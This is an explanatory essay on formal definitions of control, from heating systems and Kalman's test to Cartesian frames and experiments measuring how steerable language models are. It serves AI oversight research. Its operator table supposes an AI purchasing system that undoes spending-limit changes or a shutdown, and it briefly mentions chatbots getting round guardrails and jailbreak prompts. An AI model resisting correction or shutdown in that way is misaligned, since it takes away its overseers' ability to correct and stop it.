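# What it means to control a system: formal definitions of controllability and their use in overseeing AI

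## What it means to control a system

Someone or something controls a system by adjusting it in order to get a particular result. Engineers have formal definitions of control, and philosophers use the idea to distinguish actions from things that merely happen. The idea also appears in AI regulation. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the European Union has a Code of Practice for the developers of such systems, which names four systemic risks to assess, and losing control is among them.

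A domestic heating system is a small example of a system to be controlled. The boiler of an apartment building pumps hot water into a flat through one pipe with one valve. The pipe feeds two radiators beyond the valve, one in the front room and one in the back, so opening the valve warms both rooms and closing it lets both cool. The tenant wants both rooms at about 20 degrees.

A system is whatever someone is controlling, marked off from its surroundings. Here the system is the pipe, valve, radiators and rooms, the surroundings include the weather and the boiler, and the controller is the tenant. An aspect of the system is any feature of it that can vary, such as the temperature of the front room, the opening of the valve or the rust in the pipe. An input is a quantity that the controller can set directly, and the only one here is the valve's opening, u, which ranges from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully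 open). The state is a snapshot of the quantities that, together with the inputs and whatever arrives from outside, determine how the system will behave next. Two numbers are enough for this flat, namely the temperature T₁ of the front room and the temperature T₂ of the back room. The tenant chooses u and in time gets a pair (T₁, T₂). Her goal is a condition on that pair, for instance that both temperatures lie between 19 and 21. The engineering test of controllability, which IEEE's *Controllability* traces to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960, checks whether one valve could give her any pair she liked.

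A tenant heating her room sets a valve, but she cares about the temperature, which she reads from a thermometer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a 1996 entry in an online reference work on cybernetics (the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things), similarly distinguishes the variables a controller affects directly from those it observes. The system's own dynamics connect the two, and disturbances, such as an open window, also affect what the controller observes. The controller compares its observations with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. In this scheme, the controller may change the system in any way, while the system affects the controller only through what the controller perceives. This is an idealisation, because a system can also affect its controller in other ways, as when a cold room stiffens the tenant's fingers.

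Where a system ends is partly a matter of choice. Suppose the landlord fits a thermostat that works the valve. If the thermostat is part of the system, the tenant sends the system a command when she turns the dial. If the system is only the pipes and rooms, the thermostat controls it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* makes the general point that the difference between commanding a system and intervening in it directly depends on how one defines the systems.

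Principia Cybernetica Web allows a thermostat to count as a controller, since on its account a goal may simply be built into a device. In *A Control Theory of Action*, the philosopher Mikayla Kelley also requires a controller to represent the outcome as something to bring about, and the representation has to be the controller's own. A sunflower growing toward the sun has no such representation, and a thermostat probably has none either. If it has none, the tenant controls the temperature by using the thermostat. Calling the thermostat a controller still does little harm as long as one remembers that the tenant chose the temperature it maintains.

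### Influence, prediction and luck

The afternoon sun heats the front room and changes T₁, just as the valve does, but few people would say that the sun controls the room, because it has no target temperature. Some cyberneticians have used the word more loosely. The glossary of Principia Cybernetica Web includes a definition by Krippendorff that counts any constraining effect on a variable as control, which makes it hard to exclude the sun. The glossary also gives Arbib's definition, in which control means choosing a system's inputs so that its state or outputs change in a desired way, or close to it.

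Engineers have sided with Arbib. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes two textbook definitions, by Nise and by Doyle and co-authors, that both refer to a desired output. *Control System*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, refers to deliberate guidance or manipulation toward a prescribed value. Kelley uses the example of a driver who waves at a friend and knocks the steering wheel with her arm to explain why control requires an aim. The driver has moved the wheel but has not controlled it, because she would not have counted any position of the wheel as a success or a failure.

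A controller's aim also determines what she controls. Suppose the tenant opens the valve to warm the front room, and a fern in the back room wilts in the heat. Turning the valve did both, but she controlled only the warming. Kelley says that control is relative to a description, so a man may control his arm's movement as the raising of an arm but not as the knocking over of a cup. A question about whether the tenant controls the heating therefore needs to specify which aspect of it.

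Creating something on purpose is also not the same as controlling what it then does. In *Emergence and Control*, the pseudonymous forum writer meanderingmoose (2020) gives the example of a whirlpool. A person can make one just by dropping a rock into a river, but to control its behaviour they would have to know how the size and shape of the rock interact with the speed and depth of the water. This seems right, and it also applies to AI developers, who can train a model without understanding how it represents what it has learned. But meanderingmoose also claims that keeping the whirlpool 3 centimetres wide is as hard as prescribing everything it does, since both require a complete mathematical model. That looks too strong for control in general. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without a model of the air currents, because it only has to measure the temperature and correct it.

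Prediction is easy to mistake for control because good controllers often rely on it. Suppose a neighbour of a two-room flat has the weather forecast, the boiler's timetable and years of notes on the tenant's habits. He can predict tomorrow's noon temperature in both rooms to within half a degree, but he can't control it, because he has no key to the flat and so no input he can change. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about the sunrise. The sun will almost certainly rise every day, so anyone who made that a goal would see it met, but humanity does not control the sunrise, because it would happen without any human action.

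Prediction lets a controller correct for a change before its effects arrive, a strategy called feedforward. The Open University's teaching material describes a controller that monitors a critical input, uses a model to predict the effect on the output, and makes an adjustment ahead of the event. A tenant uses feedforward when she reads that frost is coming and opens the valve an hour early. The forecast is useful to her because she can reach the valve, but she could manage without it, as a thermostat does. A thermostat doesn't predict when somebody will open a window. It responds once the temperature has dropped, and it depends only on the fact that more hot water makes the room warmer.

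Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control over AI occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and they argue that someone who cannot predict a system's actions cannot reliably control them. This argument is persuasive when a single action could do irreversible damage, because the controller then has to act beforehand. It is weaker when people can watch the system and correct it in time. Prediction is also not sufficient for control, since a developer could forecast every mistake a model makes and still be unable to change any of them.

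A person can also act on a goal and get what she wants by luck, without controlling anything. The tenant turns the handle to where she thinks 20 degrees should be, not knowing that the valve has seized half open and the handle turns freely on the stem. The night is mild, and in the morning both rooms are at 20. Kelley's example is a driver who forms the intention to turn the wheel left just as a strong wind turns it left. Chin and colleagues mention the lottery, which an honest player can win, but not reliably.

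The difference between the lucky tenant and one who has control lies in what would have happened otherwise. Kelley distinguishes two ways in which a success can be more than an accident. It can be robust, meaning it would still have happened in slightly different circumstances, or it can be sensitive to the aim, meaning a different aim would have brought a different result. She compares a basketball player who can make a plain free throw in any weather, tired or fresh, with one who can bounce the ball in off the rim or the backboard as she chooses, but only under very exact conditions. Heating systems can differ in the same way. A thermostat that the landlord has locked at 20 is robust because it keeps the rooms at 20 through a frost, but a tenant who prefers 17 can't change it. A bare valve is sensitive to her aim because it lets her choose 17 or 20 on a calm day, but the rooms get cold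 when the wind picks up. On Kelley's view, both players have a good deal of control, though of different kinds, and each kind comes in degrees.

However, robust success is not enough for control. If the tenant happens to want 20 degrees, the locked thermostat reliably gives her that temperature, but she doesn't control it. Kelley gives the example of a person who hears her stomach gurgle and resolves to digest. She will dependably digest, but her resolution has nothing to do with it. To have control, a person's aim must help explain the success. Even this is not sufficient. In another of Kelley's examples, a patient decides to kick his leg, and a mind-reading doctor who wants to oblige him taps his knee with a hammer. The patient's aim helps explain the kick because the doctor acted on it, but the doctor is in control. If the patient had known of the doctor's habit and used it, both would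 have controlled the kick, in different ways and to different degrees. Similarly, a landlord who guesses the tenant's wishes and sets the valve to suit them keeps her warm without putting her in control, unless she knows what he does and uses him to get it done.

### A working definition

A working definition that fits these cases is that controlling a system means adjusting aspects of it on purpose, in a way the system supports, so that it keeps working as it otherwise would and serves the controller's goals. Having control means being able to do this, so a tenant who leaves the valve alone on a mild day still has control.

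A man asleep on his sofa rolls onto the remote control and turns the television down. The television keeps the new volume and works as before, but he did not turn it down on purpose. The phrase "on purpose" must also exclude the case of the seized valve, where the tenant meant the rooms to reach 20 degrees and they did. It must therefore mean that the change came about through the person's aim and roughly in the way they had in mind. This is stricter than Kelley's account. She discusses Donald Davidson's case of a climber who intends to drop his partner, becomes so upset at the thought that his hands shake, and drops him. Kelley grants the climber a small degree of control, but under the working definition he has none, because he did not let go on purpose.

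Support requires that a change last without the system pushing back and without damage to the system. Someone who pushes open a door with a spring closer has adjusted it deliberately, but the spring pushes back, and the door shuts as soon as she lets go. If she rips the closer off, the door stays open but can no longer close itself. Neither case counts as control under this definition. Principia Cybernetica Web defines control more broadly and lets the controller do anything to the controlled system, "including the destruction of S", so smashing a radio to silence it would count as controlling it. Principia Cybernetica Web chose this breadth to make control as universal a building unit as possible, and it concedes that most writers would not call some of its cases control. The narrower definition is more useful to anyone who needs the system to keep working afterwards.

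The same clause helps with a more radical objection from some social theorists, who deny that outsiders can control organisations or publics at all. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that an outside agent can only "perturb" such a system. They recommend "attunement" instead, by which they mean intervening in ways that are viable within the system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that the proposed methods, observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions, are close to what they call control. The methods are even closer to the working definition, because supporting a system means intervening in ways it can absorb while continuing to operate.

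The last part of the working definition concerns goals. If a traveller deliberately sets her alarm for six and it rings at six, but her flight left at five, the clock did what she set it to do without serving her goal. Most people would probably still say she controlled the clock, and she would also meet NIST's definition, which requires only that the prescribed value be achieved. The working definition also requires that the result serve her goal, because people rarely want a setting for its own sake. Chin and colleagues go further and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

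The definition does not require the controller to govern every aspect of a system. A tenant with one valve cannot come close to doing so, but she may still control the temperature of her rooms very well.

### Why the debate about AI needs a definition

Chin and colleagues observe that even authors who write at length about losing control of AI often do not first define control. For example, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This description does not explain what control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some refer to control and others to oversight, in which people watch a system, judge what it does, and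 stop or correct it.

Some documents do specify what control involves. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". These lists are more informative than the word "control" alone, but a person can have some of the listed abilities without the others. A tenant with a stopcock and a broken valve can shut her heating off but cannot set it to 20 degrees. With only a list to go by, two careful people could disagree about whether she has lost control of it.

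Some AI research, such as *Subtypes of Control in AI Alignment* (2025), also uses "control" more narrowly to mean arrangements that prevent an AI from causing unacceptably bad outcomes even if it is trying to.

In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner called loss of control "poorly defined to date" and said that it covers a very wide spectrum of phenomena. At the mild end, a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically counts as a loss-of-control event. Under the working definition, the operator has lost control of one aspect of the system, whether it keeps to that rule, but may still be able to retrain the model, restrict its access or switch it off. The seriousness of the loss depends on which aspects the operator no longer controls and which of the operator's goals depended on them.

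## Which outcomes a controller can bring about

A tenant with one valve and two rooms can get some pairs of temperatures and not others. To find out which, control engineers start from a model of how the state changes from one moment to the next. The simplest useful model is linear:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t and u(t) is the input. The matrix A describes how the system changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. For the flat, x is the pair (T₁, T₂), with both temperatures measured in degrees above what the rooms would have with the heating off. If the unheated temperature is 12 degrees, (8, 8) means 20 degrees in both rooms. Each step lasts an hour, and B = (1, 1), so a fully open valve (u = 1) adds one degree an hour to each room. If A = diag(0.9, 0.9), the matrix with 0.9s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each room keeps nine tenths of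 its extra warmth every hour, and no heat passes between the rooms.

### Kalman's test

Kalman's definition, which engineers now call state controllability, requires that for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes the system from the one to the other in finite time. To check this for the flat, write out what happens over two hours:

x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1)

The first term is the state the rooms would have reached with the valve shut. The other two are what the tenant adds, the columns AB and B in amounts she chooses. If the two columns point in different directions, she can combine them to produce any pair of numbers. If they lie on one line, she can only shift the state along that line.

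For a state of n numbers, the general test is to put the columns B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in a matrix and find its rank, the number of independent directions among the columns. The system is controllable if the rank is n. Waiting longer than n steps adds no new directions, because every later column is a combination of the earlier ones.

With equal rooms, B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9). These vectors lie on one line, so the rank is 1 and the flat fails the rank test. The tenant can warm or cool the rooms together, but she cannot affect the difference between them, which shrinks by a tenth every hour. If the front room starts 2 degrees warmer than the back, it will still be about 0.7 degrees warmer after ten hours.

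Now suppose the back room has a draughty window and keeps only eight tenths of its extra warmth, so that A = diag(0.9, 0.8). AB becomes (0.9, 0.8), the rank is 2, and the flat passes. The different rates of cooling give the tenant something to exploit. To get from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in two hours, she needs

0.9u(0) + u(1) = 1
0.8u(0) + u(1) = 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives u(0) = 10, and then u(1) = −8. She heats both rooms hard and then cools them hard, and the front room ends up one degree warmer because it retained more of the heat.

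No valve can supply these inputs. The first requires ten times the heat that a fully open valve supplies, and the second requires the radiators to remove heat from the rooms at eight times that rate. The rooms also pass through the state (10, 10) after the first hour, which is 22 degrees in each. That is harmless in a flat, but the definition would allow a system to pass through any state on the way to its target, including one far outside its normal range.

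The definition also does not require the system to stay at the target. To keep the rooms at (1, 0) for another hour, the tenant would need an input of 0.1 for the front room and 0 for the back, but her one valve sets the same input for both. Under a constant input u the rooms settle at (10u, 5u), so she can hold only pairs in which the front room has twice the extra warmth of the back.

A system can fail Kalman's test and still give its owner the outcome she wants, and a system that passes can be uncontrollable with a real valve. This tenant wants about 20 degrees in both rooms. In the flat that fails the test, both rooms settle at 20 when she sets the valve to 0.8. In the flat that passes, the back room never gets more than 5 degrees above its unheated temperature, so it stays at 17 or below however she works the valve.

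### Reachable sets and outputs

The tenant would learn more from the reachable set, which contains all the states that the available inputs can produce from a given starting point. If the draughty flat starts at (0, 0) and its valve opens between 0 and 1, the front room can never be more than 10 degrees above its unheated temperature, and the back room never more than 5. The back room can also never be warmer than the front room, since the front room keeps more of any heat supplied. The reachable set therefore excludes most of the temperature pairs that are reachable according to Kalman's test.

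The pair (1, 0) is also unreachable, because the back room is at exactly 0 only if nobody has opened the valve. But the tenant can come close by opening the valve fully for a few days until the rooms are near (10, 5), then shutting it and waiting 22 hours. The rooms cool to about (0.98, 0.04), which is hard to distinguish from (1, 0) without a good thermometer. If she has only two hours, the largest difference she can produce between the rooms is a tenth of a degree. A statement about what is reachable therefore needs a starting point, a range of inputs, a time limit and a tolerance.

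It also needs to specify what the controller is trying to change, since people seldom care about the whole state. Engineers compute the quantities of interest, called outputs, from the state x as y = Cx. They call a system output controllable if suitable inputs can bring y to any value in finite time. The test is the same as before but with C multiplied in, so the columns of CB, CAB and so on must span as many independent directions as there are outputs. If the tenant of the equal flat cares only about the front room, then C = (1, 0) and there is one output. The flat is output controllable even though its full state is uncontrollable.

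Output controllability fits the working definition of control better than state controllability does, because that definition is about adjusting particular aspects of a system. But a test on the front room gives no information about the back room. Limits on the inputs also restrict which outputs a controller can reach, just as they restrict which states it can reach.

### Outcomes that hold whatever the environment does

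In the equations so far, only the tenant acts on the rooms. In most real cases something else acts too, and the controller doesn't know in advance what it will do. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a framework for such cases in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first in a series of posts on agency. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent (unrelated to the matrix A), a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns each pair of options (a, e) a resulting world, a·e, from a set W. One can write a small frame as a table, with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

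A set S of worlds stands for an outcome, such as all the worlds in which it rains. The definitions, which Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, restates and connects to the rest of the theory, are these:

- Ensure: the sets S for which some a in A gives a world inside S for every e in E.
- Prevent: the sets S for which some a in A gives a world outside S for every e in E.
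- Ctrl: the sets that are in both Ensure and Prevent.

In the table, an agent can ensure an outcome if every cell in at least one row falls within that outcome, and can prevent it if every cell in at least one row falls outside it. The agent must be able to do both to control the outcome. The tenant with the locked thermostat can ensure 20 degrees but can't prevent it, so she doesn't control that outcome.

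Suppose an operator runs an AI system that buys supplies for a company up to a high daily spending limit. She can leave it running, lower the limit, or switch the system off. The system either accepts what she does or undoes it, and if it undoes a change, spending is high again.

| Operator's option | System accepts | System undoes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave running | high | high |
| Lower the limit | low | high |
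| Switch off | off | high |

We first assume that the system accepts, so only the left column applies. The operator can ensure "low" by lowering the limit and prevent it by leaving the system running, so "low" is controllable. "High" and "off" are also controllable, as is any combination of two of the three outcomes, such as "low or off".

When both columns are possible, no outcome is controllable. The operator can ensure "high" by leaving the system alone, but she can't prevent it, because every row now contains "high". She can prevent "low" but can't ensure it. Her options are the same as before, and the system may in fact accept every change she makes, but the possibility that it won't is enough to leave her with no controllable outcomes.

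The operator regains some control if the system can still undo a change to the limit but can no longer undo a shutdown. The bottom row then reads "off" in both columns. Like the tenant with a stopcock and a broken valve, she controls whether the system is off but not whether spending is low, since no row guarantees low spending.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* contains an example that makes the worst-case test look too strict. An agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the environment chooses rain or sun. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. Garrabrant then adds a third possibility for the environment, in which a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. The agent has no option that prevents the meteor or gives it an umbrella in that case, so under this test it controls nothing. Few people would conclude that they have no control over whether they carry an umbrella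 because a meteor might have struck.

Garrabrant responds with an operation called "assume", which removes some of the environment's options. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent regains its controllables. Even without that assumption, the agent can ensure the weaker outcome that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor.

The reply works well for meteors, but the operator's case needs more care because the column she would like to remove concerns the system she wants to control. If she assumes that the system accepts changes, she controls spending under the definition, but only because she has assumed what she needed to show. She needs separate evidence for the assumption, such as a record of changes that the system has kept, or a design that gives it no way to restore the limit. The frame also has no probabilities. A column that comes up once in a billion runs counts as much as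 one that comes up every second day, so somebody has to decide which possibilities are remote enough to leave out, and two people who agree on the table can disagree about that.

Cartesian frames can also represent what an agent learns before it acts. If the agent sees the weather first, it can also choose to carry the umbrella only in rain or only in sun. This lets it control whether its choice matches the weather, which it could not do before. To do so, it needs a different response to each kind of weather. This illustrates requisite variety, W. Ross Ashby's condition that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

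In this framework, an agent observes a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact in any way it likes. Garrabrant proves that, apart from degenerate cases, an agent can't both observe and control the same fact. An agent that did both could choose to make the fact false whenever it is true. A thermostat can still measure the temperature and control it, because a world in this framework is a whole history, and the temperature it observes at noon is a different fact from the temperature it controls at one o'clock.

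### Measuring the reachable outputs of generative models

Researchers have tried to find out by experiment which outputs a language model's available inputs can produce, because nobody can write down the model's full table or solve its equations by hand as one can for two rooms. They treat the text so far as the state and the prompt as the input.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce that sentence within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction to meaningful sentences and reports experiments on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The researchers searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make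 a chosen token the model's most likely next one.

When the target was the token that came next in the article, the search found a working prompt in over 97% of 5,000 cases. When the targets were the model's 75 most likely next tokens, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the targets came from the whole vocabulary, regardless of likelihood, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. These figures are lower bounds because the search can miss prompts that work. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, so a low probability is poor evidence that no prompt can produce an output.

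Bhargava and colleagues also proved a bound in the other direction for a single attention layer, the part of a language model in which information passes between tokens. The layer's output is the sum of contributions from the fixed text and the prompt. If the fixed text moves the output away from the target by more than a certain amount, no prompt of k tokens can offset this. That amount grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can reach more outputs. The theorem resembles the limit on the tenant's valve, but it covers only one layer. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether a whole model divides into controllable and uncontrollable parts, as the equal flat divides into the two rooms' combined warmth and the difference between them.

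These results concerned single tokens and older models. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations and properties of the output, such as how formal a text is. Their definition is close to output controllability. A model is controllable on a set of output values if, for every opening of the conversation and every value in the set, some sequence of user inputs reaches that value. In practice they require only that each value be reachable, within a tolerance, from at least 90% of openings.

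Cheng and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the model's internals. From one opening, they draw requests at random, run the conversation and record the results. They divide the output scale into N bins. If a random request leads to a particular bin with probability at least p, the chance that m independent runs all miss that bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that they miss any such bin is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten bins and p = 0.05, 104 runs bring this below 5%. The bound held when they checked it by simulation, where around 40 runs would have been enough. They then repeat the procedure from many openings, at least 57 with their settings, and keep only the bins reached from every opening.

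In the main experiment, the user asked for a story at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and an automatic scorer rated the result. If the score missed the requested level, the user replied with the score and said whether the story was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have three or four billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, none covered the full scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM did not.

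The feedback helped less than one might expect. The models often overshot, although each message told them both the target and their last score. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen for a formality of about 96%. It replied "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.6%. Told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once". The experiment counts this as a success because the score is within 0.1 (10 percentage points) of the target, even though Qwen returned to the wording it had been asked to make less formal.

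Performance on one task was a poor guide to performance on another. When asked to write a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma was reliable over 61% of the range, SmolLM over 18% and Qwen over 7%. Qwen tended to fall back on stock sentences, such as the quick brown fox. When asked to name an even or an odd number, however, Qwen was perfect, while the other two were not controllable over both answers. SmolLM usually gave the right kind of number, but not often enough to meet the definition, which requires success from nearly every opening.

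Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share of the formality scale that the user could reach rose steadily with model size. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's formality was still off by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Image generators also had trouble with simple requests. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best one, FLUX-s, had a median error of about 3.5 objects, although its counts rose with the number requested.

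Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and that developers should measure it instead of assuming it. This conclusion is fair for the models they tested, which are small by the standards of 2026. Results improved with model size, so it is risky to extend the numbers to the largest systems. They also say that the guarantees hold only for the chosen requests, openings and scoring method.

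At p = 0.05, the guarantee doesn't cover outputs produced by fewer than one request in twenty. That is reasonable for checking whether ordinary users can get formal prose, but far too coarse for checking whether a model can ever give dangerous instructions. Lowering p to near 0.001 covers rarer outputs but can raise the number of runs toward ten million. A deliberate search like that of Bhargava and colleagues is better at finding rare outputs, though it can't show that none remain.

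Both studies measure one property of the output at a time. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) instead places requests and outputs in a space with several dimensions, such as reading level and length. It splits the error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction, and side effects, which are changes in directions the user didn't ask about, like the wilting of the tenant's fern. Side effects were common even in strong language models, and rewording the prompt did little to prevent them. Generating several answers and picking the best one worked but required repeated prompting. Further training reduced the error but didn't remove the side effects.

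### The case for control theory in alignment

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that much alignment research reports how particular models behaved in particular tests, which makes the results hard to generalise or compare. There is also little work on how different controls affect one another. Perrier therefore proposes ten layers, from hardware through training and model behaviour up to society. Engineers would prove something about each layer that the layer above could rely on.

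Perrier illustrates the idea with a toy model of two layers. In the first, a developer subtracts an input u from an AI's weights, w, and random noise also changes them. In the second, a safety score y equals c·w plus more noise. Standard methods yield a rule for adjusting the weights and a rule for estimating them from the score.

The toy model passes Kalman's test because the developer has a separate input for every weight, as if each radiator in the building had its own valve. The difficulty with real models is how billions of weights together produce behaviour, which the toy model replaces with a known linear formula. The estimation is also weak, because a single score measures only one combination of the weights. Unless the noise is confined to a single direction, uncertainty about the other combinations grows without limit, so the steady-state estimator that Perrier writes down doesn't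 exist.

Perrier anticipates the objection that modern AI systems are too large and too nonlinear for this kind of treatment, and replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. Approximate models do give useful bounds for aircraft, where engineers know roughly how wrong their models can be. Nobody has such an estimate for a large language model, and Perrier lists "tractable but faithful formal models" of AI agents among the tasks for future research. The paper makes a reasonable case for trying this approach, but it doesn't prove a safety guarantee for any actual AI system. Cheng and colleagues give Perrier some support, since they obtain guarantees without a model of the internals, but these are much narrower than the ones Perrier hopes for.

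### Knowing which input to use, and wanting the result

Kalman's definition requires that a suitable input exist, but not that the controller know which one it is. The same is true of Ensure and Prevent. A visitor standing in front of a safe with a six-digit code has a million options, one of which opens the safe while the rest leave it shut. On Garrabrant's definition, she can ensure that it opens and can prevent it from opening, so she controls whether it opens. Most people would say she doesn't control this if she doesn't know the code.

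The heating example has the same gap. To calculate the inputs 10 and −8, the tenant had to know the starting temperatures and how fast each room cools. If the back room keeps 0.82 of its extra warmth instead of 0.8, the same inputs leave it at 0.2 degrees instead of 0, because the first input multiplies her error of 0.02 by ten.

Cheng and colleagues deal with part of this by measuring calibration, or how closely the output follows the request, separately from controllability. Their test of image saturation, or colour intensity, shows why. They write in the main text that saturation is not controllable, but they report in an appendix that FLUX-s and SDXL reached the whole range. For both models, the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. A user who kept trying could eventually get a picture as vivid as she liked, but asking for it would hardly help, which in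 Kelley's terms means that the result is not sensitive to her aim.

The definitions also don't take into account whether anyone wants the outcome. A boiler that could heat the flat to 60 degrees would enlarge the tenant's reachable set without making her better off. For a language model, the extra outcomes can be harmful, and the person who chooses the input may not be the one responsible for the system. One of the two search methods that Bhargava and colleagues used to find their prompts had earlier been used to find "jailbreak" prompts, which get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. The outputs such a prompt can reach are within the control of whoever types it. Garrabrant deliberately leaves goals out because the theory is about what an agent could do, and preferences can be added later. Anyone who uses these definitions to judge an operator's control of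 an AI system has to supply the goal.

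## Adjusting a system without breaking it or being undone by it

Kalman's definition allows any state as a target, including states that would wreck the system. In *Elbow Room*, a 1984 book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a definition that excludes those states: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A system's normal states are those it can be in while still working as the kind of system it is. For a radio, they include every station and every volume down to silence, but not a heap of broken plastic. Smashing a radio to silence it therefore isn't control under Dennett's definition, though it is under the one in Principia Cybernetica Web.

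Dennett requires more than the working definition does, because "whichever" covers the whole normal range. A tenant with one valve can't reach every ordinary pair of room temperatures, so she doesn't control her flat in his sense. He requires less in other ways, because his definition restricts where the system ends up but not how it gets there. The tenant's two rooms passed through a much hotter state than the target on the way. The definition also doesn't require the system to stay in the target state or to arrive undamaged. A rider who whips an exhausted horse into a gallop has put it in a normal state for a horse, even though doing so may kill it.

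The working definition deals with such cases by requiring the system to support the adjustment. Support combines three conditions:

- Persistence: the aspect keeps its new value for as long as the controller's command stands, and the system doesn't work to reverse it.
- Modularity: the adjustment changes one setting or mechanism and leaves the system's other mechanisms as they were.
- Function: the system still does the work that makes it the kind of system it is.

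### Persistence

A change can fade even when the system does not resist it. A heated flat cools when the tenant shuts the heating valve, a car slows when the driver lifts her foot off the accelerator, and a door with a spring closer shuts when someone lets go of it. The mathematics is much the same in all three cases, although only the door seems to undo what someone did to it. Each quantity returns faster the further it is from its resting value. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models*, a paper about how organisms keep quantities such as body temperature steady, explains that stability generally requires this kind of negative feedback, in which a variable influences its own rate of change. So feedback alone does not show that a system is working against its controller.

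In *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, the philosopher Jason Winning takes up MacKay's 1964 suggestion that the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all its energy. A driver's foot determines how much fuel the engine burns, and the engine moves the car. Someone holding open a spring-loaded door, however, supplies all the force that holds the spring back. So the car supports the driver's adjustment, even if she has to keep her foot down all day, but the door doesn't support being held open. Winning adds that what the controller detects must be systematically related to what then happens to the controlled mechanism. Without this requirement, a spark that burns down a barn would count as controlling it, because the spark supplies very little of the energy.

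*Control* (tsvibt, 2022), a forum essay on how the parts of a mind direct one another, describes someone who sets a thermostat to 90°F (32°C) and also turns on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work noticeably harder. If the air conditioner were strong enough to overpower the furnace, the thermometer would show a lasting change. Someone who read only the thermometer would conclude that nothing was opposing the change, even though the furnace was running at full power to reverse it. A test of persistence therefore has to measure how hard the system is working as well as where it ends up.

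Persistence also comes in degrees. Joshua Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, measures a person's control over an outcome by how often she succeeds when she tries across a large and well-selected set of circumstances. His example is a darts player who, in 100 throws, hits the bullseye 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. One can measure an adjustment the same way, by how often it lasts under different loads, seasons or moods, and how closely the system keeps to it.

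### Modularity

The theory of causation provides a more exact statement of the requirement that other mechanisms stay as they were. Judea Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, one for each mechanism. An intervention deletes the equation for one variable, sets that variable to a chosen value, and keeps all the other equations. James Woodward's version adds that an intervention on one variable may affect another only by way of the first. A thermostat and its room need three such rules, where T is the room's temperature, S the sensor's reading and D the number on the dial:

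Let S = T. The valve is open when S < D and shut otherwise. T rises while the valve is open and falls while it is shut.

If the tenant turns the dial from 20 to 16, D changes, and so do the valve's position, the fuel bill and the temperature, but the three rules stay the same. Modularity permits this because it requires only the rules connecting the quantities to stay the same, not the quantities themselves.

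The tenant intervenes on the dial, and the room's own mechanisms lower the temperature, T. To intervene on T directly, in Pearl's sense, she would have to replace the third rule with T = 16, so that neither the valve nor the weather could affect it. Controllers can seldom do this and usually don't need to. The room is still exposed to draughts, but the thermostat corrects for them and keeps it near 16.

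The same idea gives an exact meaning to the word "can" in Dennett's definition. *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complains that Dennett never becomes concrete enough for someone who wants to build a robot. In 1969, McCarthy had worked with Hayes on networks of automata, simple machines that pass signals to one another and change state according to fixed rules. They wanted to be able to say that automaton 1 can put automaton 3 in state 7 by time 10, but won't. To check whether it can, one replaces automaton 1's outputs with signals from outside and looks for a sequence that puts automaton 3 in state 7 in time. If there is one, automaton 1 can do it, even if it is deterministic and certain to send something else, because "can" here concerns how the rest of the network would respond to different signals.

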